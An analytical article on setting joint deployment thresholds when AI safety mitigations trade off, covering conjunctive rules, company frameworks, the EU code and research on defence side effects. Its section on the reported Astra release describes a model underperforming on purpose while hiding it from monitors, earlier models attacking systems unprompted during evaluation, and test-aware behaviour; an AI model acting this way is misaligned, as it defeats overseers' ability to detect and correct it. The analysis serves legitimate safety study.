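# Setting joint deployment thresholds when safety mitigations trade off against each other

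## Deployment gates with more than one safety limit

A deployment gate is a rule that allows or blocks the release of an AI model based on evidence about its risks. Release can mean opening a chatbot to the public, selling access to a few vetted customers, or publishing the model for anyone to download. Before release, the developer measures how the model behaves, mostly by running it on large sets of test requests and having people try to break it, and compares the results with standards it set in advance. Each safety property measured this way is a criterion, such as the rate at which misuse attempts succeed or the rate at which attackers extract personal data.

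Models seldom reach a deployment gate without safety mitigations. Developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, filter their inputs and outputs, restrict some features to trusted users, and monitor for abuse after release. The full set of these measures on one candidate release is its mitigation package. Mitigations have side effects. A filter strict enough to stop most requests for attack code will also stop some requests from people defending a hospital's network. A developer that has promised to keep several criteria under control may find that no package does so, or that the only one that does is arguably worse than another that narrowly fails. The problem of joint deployment thresholds is how to set standards for all the criteria together when improving one can worsen another.

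Simple gates are already common in software. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes one for applications built on language models. It scores every new build on five measures, each with its own threshold, and a fixed procedure turns the scores into a decision. The safety threshold requires at least 95 percent of test interactions to have no guardrail failure. The paper calls this near-zero tolerance, though it allows failures in up to one interaction in twenty. In *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), written for systems that answer questions from a store of documents, some measures are only reported, some send the release to a human reviewer, and some block it. A few critical failures, such as leaks of personal data, block the release even if someone has mistakenly set that measure to report-only, and missing evidence never counts as a pass.

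### What a model can do and what harm remains

Writing on AI safety uses the word "threshold" for two different things. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to walk a novice through making a known pathogen, that triggers a demand for stronger mitigations. The other, called a limit here, is the highest value of a criterion that the gate accepts with the mitigations in place. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes company frameworks as using the two in sequence. Crossing a capability threshold does not by itself forbid release, but it triggers an assessment of whether the safeguards have brought the risk low enough. The Forum's names for the standard used in that assessment include "residual risk threshold".

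An older Anthropic rule, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were sufficiently far from the thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it compared, and deployment mitigations in all twelve.

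Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish more sharply between risk thresholds and capability thresholds. They define risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and a risk threshold caps it directly. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold is only a proxy for such a cap. They note that OpenAI's 2023 framework used the term "risk thresholds" but defined them by what a model could do. They consider risk thresholds more principled but too hard to evaluate, partly because a company planning a launch has reasons to underestimate risk. They therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and to base decisions mostly on the capability thresholds.

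Most mitigations, such as filters, make a model's capabilities harder to access without reducing them. A model can therefore far exceed a capability threshold and still meet a strict limit on misuse. Even a model below every capability threshold can leak personal data freely.

Limits apply to residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigation. Established risk management contrasts this with inherent risk, the risk before any mitigation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the developer reassesses the risk after each round of mitigation and either adds more mitigations or holds back the release until the risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives an example in which a developer trains a model on human ratings of its answers so that it declines requests for weapons-related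 knowledge. Because that method is imperfect, the developer adds another kind of safety training to catch what gets through. Someone, the "risk owner", must then decide whether to accept that training on human ratings has also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. The developer did not intend this side effect and would notice it only by measuring it.

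A misuse success rate of 2 percent does not show how many people attempt misuse or what they do with the answers. Limits on such rates therefore fall between capability thresholds and true caps on harm. They are mostly what developers can test before release.

### The conjunctive rule

Let x stand for a mitigation package. Testing the model with x applied gives a list of numbers,

r(x) = (r_1(x), r_2(x), …, r_m(x)),

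one for each of m criteria, with lower always better. Each criterion i has a limit t_i. The conjunctive rule passes x only if

r_i(x) ≤ t_i for every i from 1 to m.

When a model must meet every safety limit, missing one by any amount blocks the release, even if the model does better than required on the others. Under a compensatory rule, a good result on one criterion can offset a bad result on another.

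An interaction occurs when a mitigation aimed at one risk changes another. Suppose the developer swaps x for x′ to lower r_i. If r_j(x′) differs from r_j(x) for some other criterion j, the two risks interact. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same setup in *One Risk Down, Another Up*. They give a model a "risk state" with nine components, including compliance with requests for illegal acts, several kinds of privacy failure and refusal of harmless questions, and compare each component before and after a defence. They call harmful interactions conflicts and helpful ones synergies, and they found statistically significant conflicts or synergies in 77.1 percent of 166 comparisons.

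Meng and colleagues also warn against comparing scores across the nine components, because they measure different types of behaviour. A 2 percent misuse rate, for example, is not equivalent to a 2 percent leakage rate. The conjunctive rule avoids such comparisons by checking each score only against its own limit. A developer can publish the limits ahead of time, and an outsider can check the result without knowing how the company weighs privacy against misuse.

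A conjunctive rule, which requires a model to pass every test, guards against bad releases but takes no account of the good models it rejects. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) analyzes this problem for suites of noisy tests. If 20 independent tests each wrongly fail a good model 5 percent of the time, a gate that requires a pass on all 20 keeps only 36 percent of the good models. Pollanen's remedy is to let a model fail a few tests. That makes sense when all the tests are rough measures of one property, but Pollanen says it does not extend to requirements "each mandatory in their own right", which belong in separate pass-all checks. Misuse, privacy and wrongful refusal are different properties, so a developer that regards each as mandatory would still need the conjunctive rule.

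NIST, the US standards agency, by contrast, says in its AI risk guidance that a comprehensive approach calls for balancing trade-offs among the characteristics that make a system trustworthy. This is closer to a compensatory rule, though the guidance gives no formula for the balancing.

### Five packages and three limits

The following example is invented, and its numbers are illustrative only. A developer has one model and five candidate packages, A to E. It measures three criteria, all in percent:

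- misuse success, the share of misuse attempts that get useful help (limit 2)
- privacy leakage, the share of extraction attacks that yield personal data (limit 3)
- wrongful refusal, the share of urgent medical requests and legitimate defensive-security requests that the model turns away (limit 5)

| Package | Misuse success (limit 2) | Privacy leakage (limit 3) | Wrongful refusal (limit 5) | Limit missed |
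|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | misuse success |
| B | 1.5 | 3.6 | 4.0 | privacy leakage |
| C | 1.9 | 2.9 | 6.0 | wrongful refusal |
| D | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | misuse success, by 0.2 |
| E | 1.9 | 2.9 | 4.9 | none |

Moving from row A to row D cuts misuse success from 4.0 to 2.2 percent but doubles leakage and triples wrongful refusals. Moving from D to E cuts misuse success by another 0.3 points but adds 0.9 points of leakage and 1.9 points of wrongful refusals.

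Only E passes all three limits, each by a tenth of a percentage point. D fails the misuse limit. Out of 1,000 misuse attempts, 22 succeed under D and 19 under E. Out of 1,000 extraction attacks, 20 succeed under D and 29 under E. Out of 1,000 urgent and legitimate requests, the model refuses 30 under D and 49 under E.

There is a decent case for E. The developer presumably had reasons for the limits it set in advance, and if it accepts 2.2 this time, someone will ask it to accept 2.4 next time. Misuse may also be the criterion where a single failure can be catastrophic, in which case three more successes in a thousand could outweigh everything else in the table. The case for D is that it has a safety margin on two criteria and narrowly misses the third, while E has no margin on any of them. A safety margin is the gap kept between the estimated risk and the limit to allow for error and change.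 Without one, a modest change in how people use the model, or a slightly better attack, could push E over all three limits at once.

Measurement error makes this worse. The table treats the rates as exact, but developers can only estimate them. Suppose the table's rates are the true ones, and the developer tests each criterion on 1,000 independent requests, passing a package if its observed rates are at or below the limits. The standard error on E's misuse rate is then about 0.4 points, four times its distance from the limit. A binomial calculation gives E roughly a 24 percent chance of passing all three tests. D, which breaks a limit, passes about 38 percent of the time, because only its misuse result is in much doubt. With a test of that size, the gate would be more likely to clear the package it should stop than the one it should pass. To show with 95 percent confidence that a true rate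 of 1.9 percent is below 2 percent, the developer would need about 50,000 test requests for that criterion alone.

Releasing neither is also possible if there is time to look for a sixth package. Applying the three limits means choosing E, but it is reasonable to doubt that this is the right choice.

### Feasibility, choice and total risk

The question "is this model safe enough to release?" combines several questions with different answers, including whether any package meets all the limits. In the example exactly one does, but only barely, since tightening any single limit by 0.2 points would leave none. A developer with no passing package cannot yet tell whether the limits are impossible to meet together or the packages it has tried are inadequate, because a sixth package might work where five have failed. Pollanen describes a similar problem with tests instead of packages. In a worked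 case, a team wants 99 percent confidence in whatever it clears, but even requiring a pass on all 12 of its tests gives only 93.7 percent. Pollanen's procedure then reports that the target is infeasible, so a team that ships anyway has to admit that it is accepting a lower standard.

The conjunctive rule separates acceptable packages from unacceptable ones but does not rank the packages within either group. If the misuse limit is loosened to 2.2, both D and E pass, and choosing between them requires another method. Established risk management has techniques for ranking, including cost-benefit analysis and methods that weight several criteria at once, but Ziosi and colleagues judge their suitability for advanced AI to be "largely untested".

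A model that comfortably passes every limit may still pose an intolerable total risk. All three limits in the example are rates, so if the number of users grows tenfold and they behave as before, the expected number of successful misuses also grows tenfold, while every percentage in the table stays the same. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks tend to accept or reject risks one at a time and either omit the combined risk or leave it implicit. They list as unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable, which the conjunctive rule assumes. Some companies do consider total risk qualitatively. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, Anthropic promises reports that assess the "overall level of risk".

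Limiting the total risk instead of each risk separately changes which rocket launches are allowed. Koessler and colleagues recount that the US space industry used to have a separate risk threshold of 30 in a million for each of three dangers at launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later switched to one threshold of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same. Under the old rule, a launch with risks of 40, 10 and 10 in a million would fail with a total of 60, while a launch with a risk of 30 in a million for each danger would pass with a total of 90. Both pass under the new rule. These risks can be added because they share a unit. Misuse success, privacy leakage and wrongful refusal have no shared unit until somebody estimates how often each kind of request will arrive and how much harm each failure does.

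## How company policies and the EU code combine separate risks

AI companies' safety frameworks and the European Union's code of practice for those companies divide the danger from a model into separate risks and assess each one. But a release is a single decision, so someone has to combine the findings about weapons, hacking and models that don't follow instructions into one yes or no, and in practice people do this by judgement. The frameworks differ mainly in who makes that judgement, how much of it they must explain, and whether a model's benefits can be weighed against its risks.

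### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can choose to meet those duties by following the *Safety & Security Chapter* of a code that the European Commission published in July 2025. The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. The chapter covers "systemic risks", which include large-scale harms such as biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

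Under Measure 4.1, the developer defines tiers for each systemic risk. Each tier is a measurable level of model capability and may also incorporate the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be one the model has not reached. The developer uses the tiers and a safety margin to determine whether each risk and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable. It must describe and justify how it reaches both conclusions.

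Neither this measure nor the one on estimating risks gives a method for computing the overall risk. A general formula would be difficult because the estimation rules allow several formats: a word such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood and impact, or a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros. A developer that rates its cyber risk "moderate" and puts a 1 percent probability on a biological disaster costing €10 billion can't add the two together. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, could supply a method, since signatories agree to interpret the chapter in line with the office's guidance.

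A developer could therefore satisfy Measure 4.1 with a conjunctive rule, a weighted score or a committee's verdict. But it must also justify the overall risk, so passing every limit is not enough. If it used a conjunctive rule, it would have to explain why several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable total, perhaps because it set each limit low enough to leave room for the others.

The safety margin has to allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that miss some of what the model can do, and people who get around the mitigations. If the three criteria in the invented example stood for systemic risks, and the developer had not already built this margin into the limits, package E would probably fail, because it barely meets each limit. No package would then pass, since D already fails the misuse limit.

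Measure 4.2 allows a developer to proceed only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add mitigations, and repeat the whole process of identifying, analysing and judging the risks. Because the repeated process covers every systemic risk, not just the one the new mitigation targets, it should reveal if a filter lowered biological risk but raised cyber risk. The European Commission's text is weaker on wrongful refusals. An introductory recital encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but the acceptance rules do not require developers to limit the loss of such capabilities.

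The developer makes the release decision itself. Before putting the model on the market, it must send the AI Office a report that justifies the decision, details the safety margins and explains how the developer reached the decision, including whether outsiders influenced it. The developer must also name the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

### Anthropic and the end of fixed safety levels

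The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 covers four catastrophic threats: known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report in which it analyses the residual risk from each threat, then assesses the overall risk and explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks.

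The list of required contents has one sentence on the overall assessment: "We will provide an overall risk assessment." Assessing even a single threat takes considerable judgement. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the chapter on misaligned models rests on eight claims. One is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Another is that if such misalignment existed, the company would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate the catastrophic harm. Because these estimates are verbal, nobody can multiply them to get a probability and compare it with the risk from biological weapons.

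The procedure is strongly compensatory because it weighs benefits against risks, so a large enough benefit can justify a risk that no mitigation has removed. Apart from a few conditional commitments, no level of risk is automatically disqualifying. The policy does not cover lesser harms, so if a model wrongly turned away doctors, that would presumably count as a reduction in its benefits.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Those two bodies must give explicit approval only when a major part of the argument is that other companies' models already pose much of the same risk. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreements with a report, but the policy gives them no power to block a release.

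Anthropic publishes Risk Reports periodically. Each report covers the company's models together, which suits the idea of total risk better than a separate gate for each model does. But a model can be released between reports. If it is significantly more capable than those already analysed, Anthropic publishes an analysis of that model's risks.

The policy was much firmer in its first version, from 2023, which required a set of mitigations, called an AI Safety Level, for each capability level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and gave competition as the main reason. It argues that total risk depends on every developer, so if one pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful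 companies set the pace. The company acknowledges that this has not yet happened but considers it likely enough to plan for. It also found that listing specific controls for future models was "overly rigid", so the policy now describes the kind of safety argument a developer should be able to make, though Anthropic concedes that companies may disagree widely about what makes a good argument.

Anthropic's experience with the earlier rules lends some support to the complaint about rigidity. The first version required a buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a model reached a dangerous level. Anthropic (2026) reports in its version history that it did not design its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, because its methods could not predict it with confidence. The company replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates in October 2024. In February 2026 it decided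 that its new model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Even with a fixed threshold, people had to use judgement to decide whether the model had crossed it.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary from inside Anthropic, predicts that some people will be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". It responds that the company could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar promises. That's a fair reading of the policy, but I doubt it would satisfy someone who had relied on those commitments.

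Anthropic withdrew this promise to pause before it had to keep it, and such promises matter most when pausing is expensive. It still promises to delay a model that can automate AI research if it has clear evidence that it leads its competitors and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that all of them can make such a case. Both promises depend on knowing a lot about competitors, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have that information.

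### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies two tiers, High and Critical, separately to biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently" minimize the associated risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical must meet the same requirement during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. Company leadership then makes the final decision, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

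This looks like a conjunctive rule, since every category at High or above needs adequate safeguards. But "sufficiently" has no numerical definition, so the advisory group in effect sets the limit while judging whether the model meets it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds.

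The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works similarly. It sets "critical capability levels" for separate dangers. Before a model's general release, a corporate governance body must approve the safety argument for each level the model has reached. Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework is closer to a fixed rule. Meta does not release a model that remains at high risk after mitigation, and it halts development of one at critical risk. Its staff still have to judge which tier a model belongs in.

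### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation, its first, in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

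OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical risks, and below High for AI self-improvement. Cybersecurity constrained the release most. OpenAI delayed parts of the release, initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, and added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can halt its work. The safeguards had to address both malicious users and a model that might attack systems on its own initiative, as earlier OpenAI models had when they compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation.

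Even the biological rating required judgement. Astra scored 63 percent on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80 percent that OpenAI uses as an indication of High capability. But Astra had refused many of the questions, and OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating a model's knowledge, which raised the score to 90 percent. With that adjustment, Astra exceeded the indicative levels on three of four tests, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as having High capability.

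Compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra was better on most safety measures but worse on some:

| Measure | Better result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of adversarial cyber requests | higher | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Safety score on severe biology requests | higher | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Score for not refusing harmless biology requests | higher | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Attacks on planted off-limits systems | lower | 55.4% | 0% |
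| Success at controlling its written reasoning when told to | lower | 16.1% | 60.9% |

OpenAI disclosed the increase in biology refusals and called it slight. An outside evaluator, SecureBio, found a larger change. Astra's safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for the earlier model. They also wrongly blocked 4.7 percent of harmless requests, up from about 1 percent. OpenAI reports that Astra was both safer and less prone to needless refusals on a broader set of requests.

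The trade-off was sharper for people who defend computer networks, who sometimes need a working demonstration of an attack to check whether a flaw is dangerous. Astra completed 2.4 percent of such tasks with ordinary access and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access program for vetted defenders. In the terms of the invented example, OpenAI applied different mitigation packages to different users, so it did not have to strike the same balance between misuse and wrongful refusal for everyone. Defenders outside the program still face the wrongful refusals. OpenAI also warned that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work with no obvious link to cybersecurity, but did not estimate how often.

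The most troubling result was in monitorability, which is not one of the three categories in which OpenAI rated Astra. Monitorability is how well overseers can detect a model's misbehaviour, for instance by reading its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose and hide it, the monitors mostly missed it. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried this without being told to, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". It released Astra anyway, on the grounds that the model was more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions. This reasoning is compensatory because it lets better behaviour offset a weaker ability to detect bad behaviour.

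But some of the evidence for better behaviour depends on the same kind of monitoring. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, against 73 for its predecessor. OpenAI identified the misbehaviour by judging the model's written reasoning, so if Astra reveals less there, part of the drop could be a drop in detection. Tests that look at actions avoid this problem, and the planted-target result in the table is a large improvement. But a model may also behave better when it suspects a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at one setting, and concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour there were not substantial evidence either way. Astra probably behaves better than its predecessor, but this is a less secure reason to accept weaker monitoring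 than the scores suggest.

OpenAI promises not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate good behaviour, but it does not state the limit. A confidential report on the safeguards informed the advisory group's recommendation and leadership's decision. The public account explains why OpenAI accepted weaker monitoring, but gives no rule for how much improvement in behaviour would have been enough to justify it.

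### Judgement or a written rule

Astra's release gives some support to holistic judgement, in which decision-makers weigh all the evidence together without a formula. Under a rule limited to the three rated categories, the loss of monitorability would not have counted. OpenAI's staff were free to consider other evidence, so they could investigate the loss and take it into account. Judgement also suits weak evidence, because a formula built on uncertain numbers would look more precise than it was. For example, OpenAI based its provisional thresholds for three new tests of Critical biological capability partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change them.

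However, the people who exercise this judgement work for the company that wants to release the model. Koessler and colleagues worry that a company planning a launch has reasons to underestimate risk, and this concern is stronger when the company can also set the standard after seeing the results. Before Astra's release, an outsider could not have worked out how much loss of monitorability OpenAI would accept. A written rule would have made that predictable, and staff who wanted to delay the release could have pointed to it.

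Companies can rewrite their rules, and Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in under three years. But when it dropped its commitment to pause, the public could see the change and object to it. A standard that exists only in the judgement of a few executives can weaken without anyone outside the company noticing.

Judgement does sometimes hold back a release. In November 2026, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be extended "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This is a real sacrifice for a company, but outsiders cannot check whether the condition has been met. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the pause, Amodei (2026) writes that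 the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and a developer that relies on judgement alone may be willing but is not required to.

A developer could set a few rules in advance and leave the rest to judgement. In the invented example, it could let a panel choose between D and E but rule out any package with a misuse rate above 2.5 percent, and require public reasons for accepting any rate above 2 percent. The EU code takes a step in this direction by requiring the developer to name the conditions under which its justification would fail, though the developer chooses those conditions. Such rules can be wrong, and nobody can write one for a risk they have not thought of. But they would make it harder for a company to lower its standards under pressure to launch.

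## How a mitigation for one risk changes the others

A developer combining risks, by judgement or by a written rule, needs to know how each mitigation affects the risks it was not designed for. Researchers who propose a defence mostly test it only against the risk it targets. Meng and colleagues set out to measure the effects on other risks in language models, and they describe their work as the first systematic attempt to do so.

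### Thirty-two defended models

The study scores each model on nine measures in three groups, with higher scores being worse on all nine. The safety group covers toxic language, compliance with requests for illegal acts, and refusal of harmless requests. The fairness group covers failure to recognise stereotypes, agreement with them, and willingness to answer questions built on them. The privacy group covers poor judgement about what is private, compliance with direct requests for sensitive information, and leakage of real email addresses under an extraction attack.

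Meng and colleagues built 18 of the defended models by applying each of six defences to three open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Two of the defences target harmful answers, two target social bias and two target private data. Other researchers had already defended and published the remaining 14 models, which have 7 to 13 billion parameters.

To compare a defended model with its original, the team ran both five times on the same prompts with matched random seeds. For each measure j outside the group that the defence targets, they calculated the relative change,

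(mean score after − mean score before) / mean score before × 100%,

and applied a paired t-test to the five pairs of scores. If the test gave p < 0.05 and the risk had risen, they called the interaction a conflict. If p < 0.05 and the risk had fallen, they called it a synergy, and anything else was inconclusive. They left out 26 comparisons in which the risk started near zero and barely moved, since a trivial change there looks enormous as a percentage.

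| Models | Comparisons | Conflicts | Synergies | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built by the team | 97 | 42 | 37 | 18 |
| Published by others | 69 | 41 | 8 | 20 |
| All | 166 | 83 | 45 | 38 |

The effect was significant in 128 comparisons, or 77.1 percent of the total. In half of all comparisons the defence made another risk worse (a conflict), and in more than a quarter it reduced another risk (a synergy). Almost all of the excess of conflicts over synergies comes from the published models. Among the models the team built, defences against harmful answers produced 17 synergies and 9 conflicts, while defences against bias produced 8 synergies and 22 conflicts.

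"Significant" is a fairly modest standard here. The five runs reuse the same trained models and prompts, so the t-test mainly rules out chance in how a model words its answers. Training the same defence again might give different results. The effects can also be tiny. One change counted as a conflict was a rise in one model's agreement with stereotypes from 41.5 to 42.4 percent. Still, if no defence had any side effects, 166 tests at this significance level would give about eight false alarms, far fewer than the 128 found.

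Some of the effects are large. The two privacy defences, NPO and RMU, both train a model to forget chosen material. On the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, NPO raised compliance with requests for illegal acts from 37.1 to 50.2 percent and lowered agreement with stereotypes from 75.0 to 57.8 percent. RMU instead lowered compliance with illegal requests, to 34.0 percent. So a developer can't tell from a defence's purpose whether it will raise or lower other risks.

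DPO, a preference-training method that teaches a model to favour the safer of two answers, had much better side effects on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Compliance with direct requests for private information fell from 46.2 to 23.2 percent, email leakage from 42.9 to 37.5 percent, and agreement with stereotypes from 41.5 to 33.1 percent. The other two measures that the team retained for this model also improved. However, DPO made the 1-billion-parameter model's judgement about privacy worse.

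To test whether any further training would have caused these changes, the team took four of the conflicts and trained the original models on a matching amount of school mathematics problems instead. The affected risk fell in two cases and rose by much less than under the defence in the other two. Loss of general ability does not explain the results either, since the largest drop on a broad knowledge test was 2.4 percentage points.

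The study has gaps that matter for a deployment gate. It covers small open models and leaves out input and output filters, which large developers rely on heavily. It compares risks only across the three groups, so it does not report whether a defence against harmful answers increases refusals of harmless requests, which is probably the trade-off developers worry about most.

Automatic scoring is another weakness. One published model, defended against bias, was scored as complying with 91.5 percent of illegal requests and refusing 95.5 percent of harmless ones, which is hard to believe of any model. The original model was not trained for conversation, and the program that detects refusals may have misread the defended model's output. If such errors are common, they would most affect the published models, which account for the excess of conflicts.

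### Side effects that direct questions miss

Mistral 7B, another open model, refused every direct request for private information both before and after a defence that trained it to unlearn harmful answers. But the share of extraction attack attempts that recovered a real email address rose from 33.8 to 54.1 percent after the defence. An evaluator who tested only direct requests would have missed this increase. Bias tests showed the same pattern, with the model still refusing every question built on a stereotype while its agreement with stereotyped statements rose from 19.1 to 48.8 percent.

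In the extraction attack, the evaluator shows the model some real pairs of names and email addresses, then has it complete a phrase such as "the email address of [name] is". This tests whether the model reveals memorised data, while direct requests test whether it recognises an improper question. A model can improve on direct requests and still leak more under the attack. With the same defence, the smallest Llama model's compliance with direct requests fell from 5.0 to 3.4 percent, but its leakage rose from 20.0 to 22.6 percent.

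An easy test can mislead a developer who didn't mean to choose one. The simplest way to look for side effects is to ask the model direct questions about each of the other risks, and a model trained to refuse will tend to do well on those.

### Shared neurons

Meng and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models in seven cases. For each risk, they chose a word that signals bad behaviour, such as "Sure" in reply to a request for illegal help, and ranked the model's neurons by how much they contributed to the probability of that word. Between 0.3 and 2.2 percent of the neurons they searched accounted for most of the effect. They then raised and lowered the activation of each neuron that ranked highly for both the targeted risk and the affected one. In every case, changing some of these shared neurons in a single direction lowered one risk and raised the other. Each case had between 30 and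 185 of these "conflict-entangled" neurons.

To test whether these neurons mattered, the team ran the defended model with only those neurons reset to their values in the original model. In the five cases where the defence had made another risk worse, this reversed between 21.5 and 94.8 percent of the increase in the signal word's probability. Resetting the same number of comparable neurons outside the lists had almost no effect. This is decent evidence that the shared neurons account for part of the effect. In the weakest case, though, nearly four-fifths of the increase came from elsewhere, and the probability of one word is a crude measure of risk.

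To repair this, the team retrained each defence while freezing the parameters attached to the conflict-entangled neurons. They continued training until the defence met its original target.

| Defence's target → affected risk | Original model | Ordinary defence | Defence with frozen neurons | Increase offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias → privacy judgement (Llama 1B) | 0.321 | 0.436 | 0.396 | 35% |
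| Private data → illegal requests (Llama 1B) | 0.371 | 0.502 | 0.419 | 63% |
| Bias → privacy judgement (Llama 8B) | 0.297 | 0.355 | 0.310 | 79% |
| Private data → recognising stereotypes (Llama 8B) | 0.590 | 0.599 | 0.590 | 100% |
| Bias → privacy judgement (Gemma 2B) | 0.319 | 0.377 | 0.262 | 196% |

The 196 percent means that the risk ended up lower than before the defence. General knowledge scores stayed within 0.7 points of the original models' scores. These are good results for a change to at most 165 neurons, and they suggest that at least some trade-offs come from the training method rather than from the risks themselves. But freezing is also a mitigation, and the team reports its effect on only one affected risk per case, so a developer who used it would have to retest all the remaining measures.

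### Memorisation as a common cause

Earlier research on simpler systems, mostly models that sort images or records into classes, proposed a more general explanation. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of side effects between defences and risks, conjecture that overfitting and memorisation underlie them. A model overfits when it is more accurate on its training data than on new data. Memorisation concerns a single training record i, and they measure it as

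P(model classifies i correctly, if trained with i) − P(model classifies i correctly, if trained without i).

A value near 1 means that the model gets the record right only because it has seen it.

Differential privacy can make a model more private but less fair. The method adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. The model memorises less, and an attacker has more trouble telling whether a given person's record was in the training data. But models often need to memorise unusual records to classify them correctly, and members of small groups are more likely to have unusual records, so their accuracy falls further than everyone else's. Adversarial training makes a model robust by training it on inputs altered to fool it, but the model tends to memorise these inputs, which makes it easier to tell who was in the training data.

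Duddu and colleagues use the idea to predict how a defence will change a risk. They list factors that affect overfitting and memorisation, such as the size of the training set and the capacity of the model, and record whether each defence and each risk goes up or down with each factor. They predict that a defence will increase a risk if both move the same way with a shared factor, and decrease it if they move in opposite ways.

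The survey's method is harder to apply when the factors conflict. Its tables list six factors shared by adversarial training and the risk of identifying training records. Four point to a lower risk and two to a higher one. Experiments show that the risk rises. The method can still give the right answer, because the user is meant to rely on the dominant factor, which here is the difference in the model's behavior between data it has seen and data it hasn't. But choosing that factor takes expert knowledge, and it is easier to choose well when the answer has already been published. The survey reports that its predictions agree with published results in most cases, but its factors come from much the same literature.

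The memorisation account fits leaks of training data well, but it is less clear how it would explain why a language model trained to forget private data starts helping with crimes.

### Predicting which defences conflict

A developer usually applies several mitigations, and one of them can disable another. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) presents Def\Con, a procedure for predicting such conflicts without training the combined model. Under Def\Con, two defences can conflict because the later one removes a weakness that the earlier one relies on, or because it overwrites the earlier one's changes. Watermarks that prove who owns a model can fail for the first reason. Many watermarks are deliberate backdoors, in which the owner trains the model to give a particular wrong answer whenever an image contains a secret pattern. A later defence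 that removes backdoors will also remove the watermark.

For two defences applied in a known order, the steps are:

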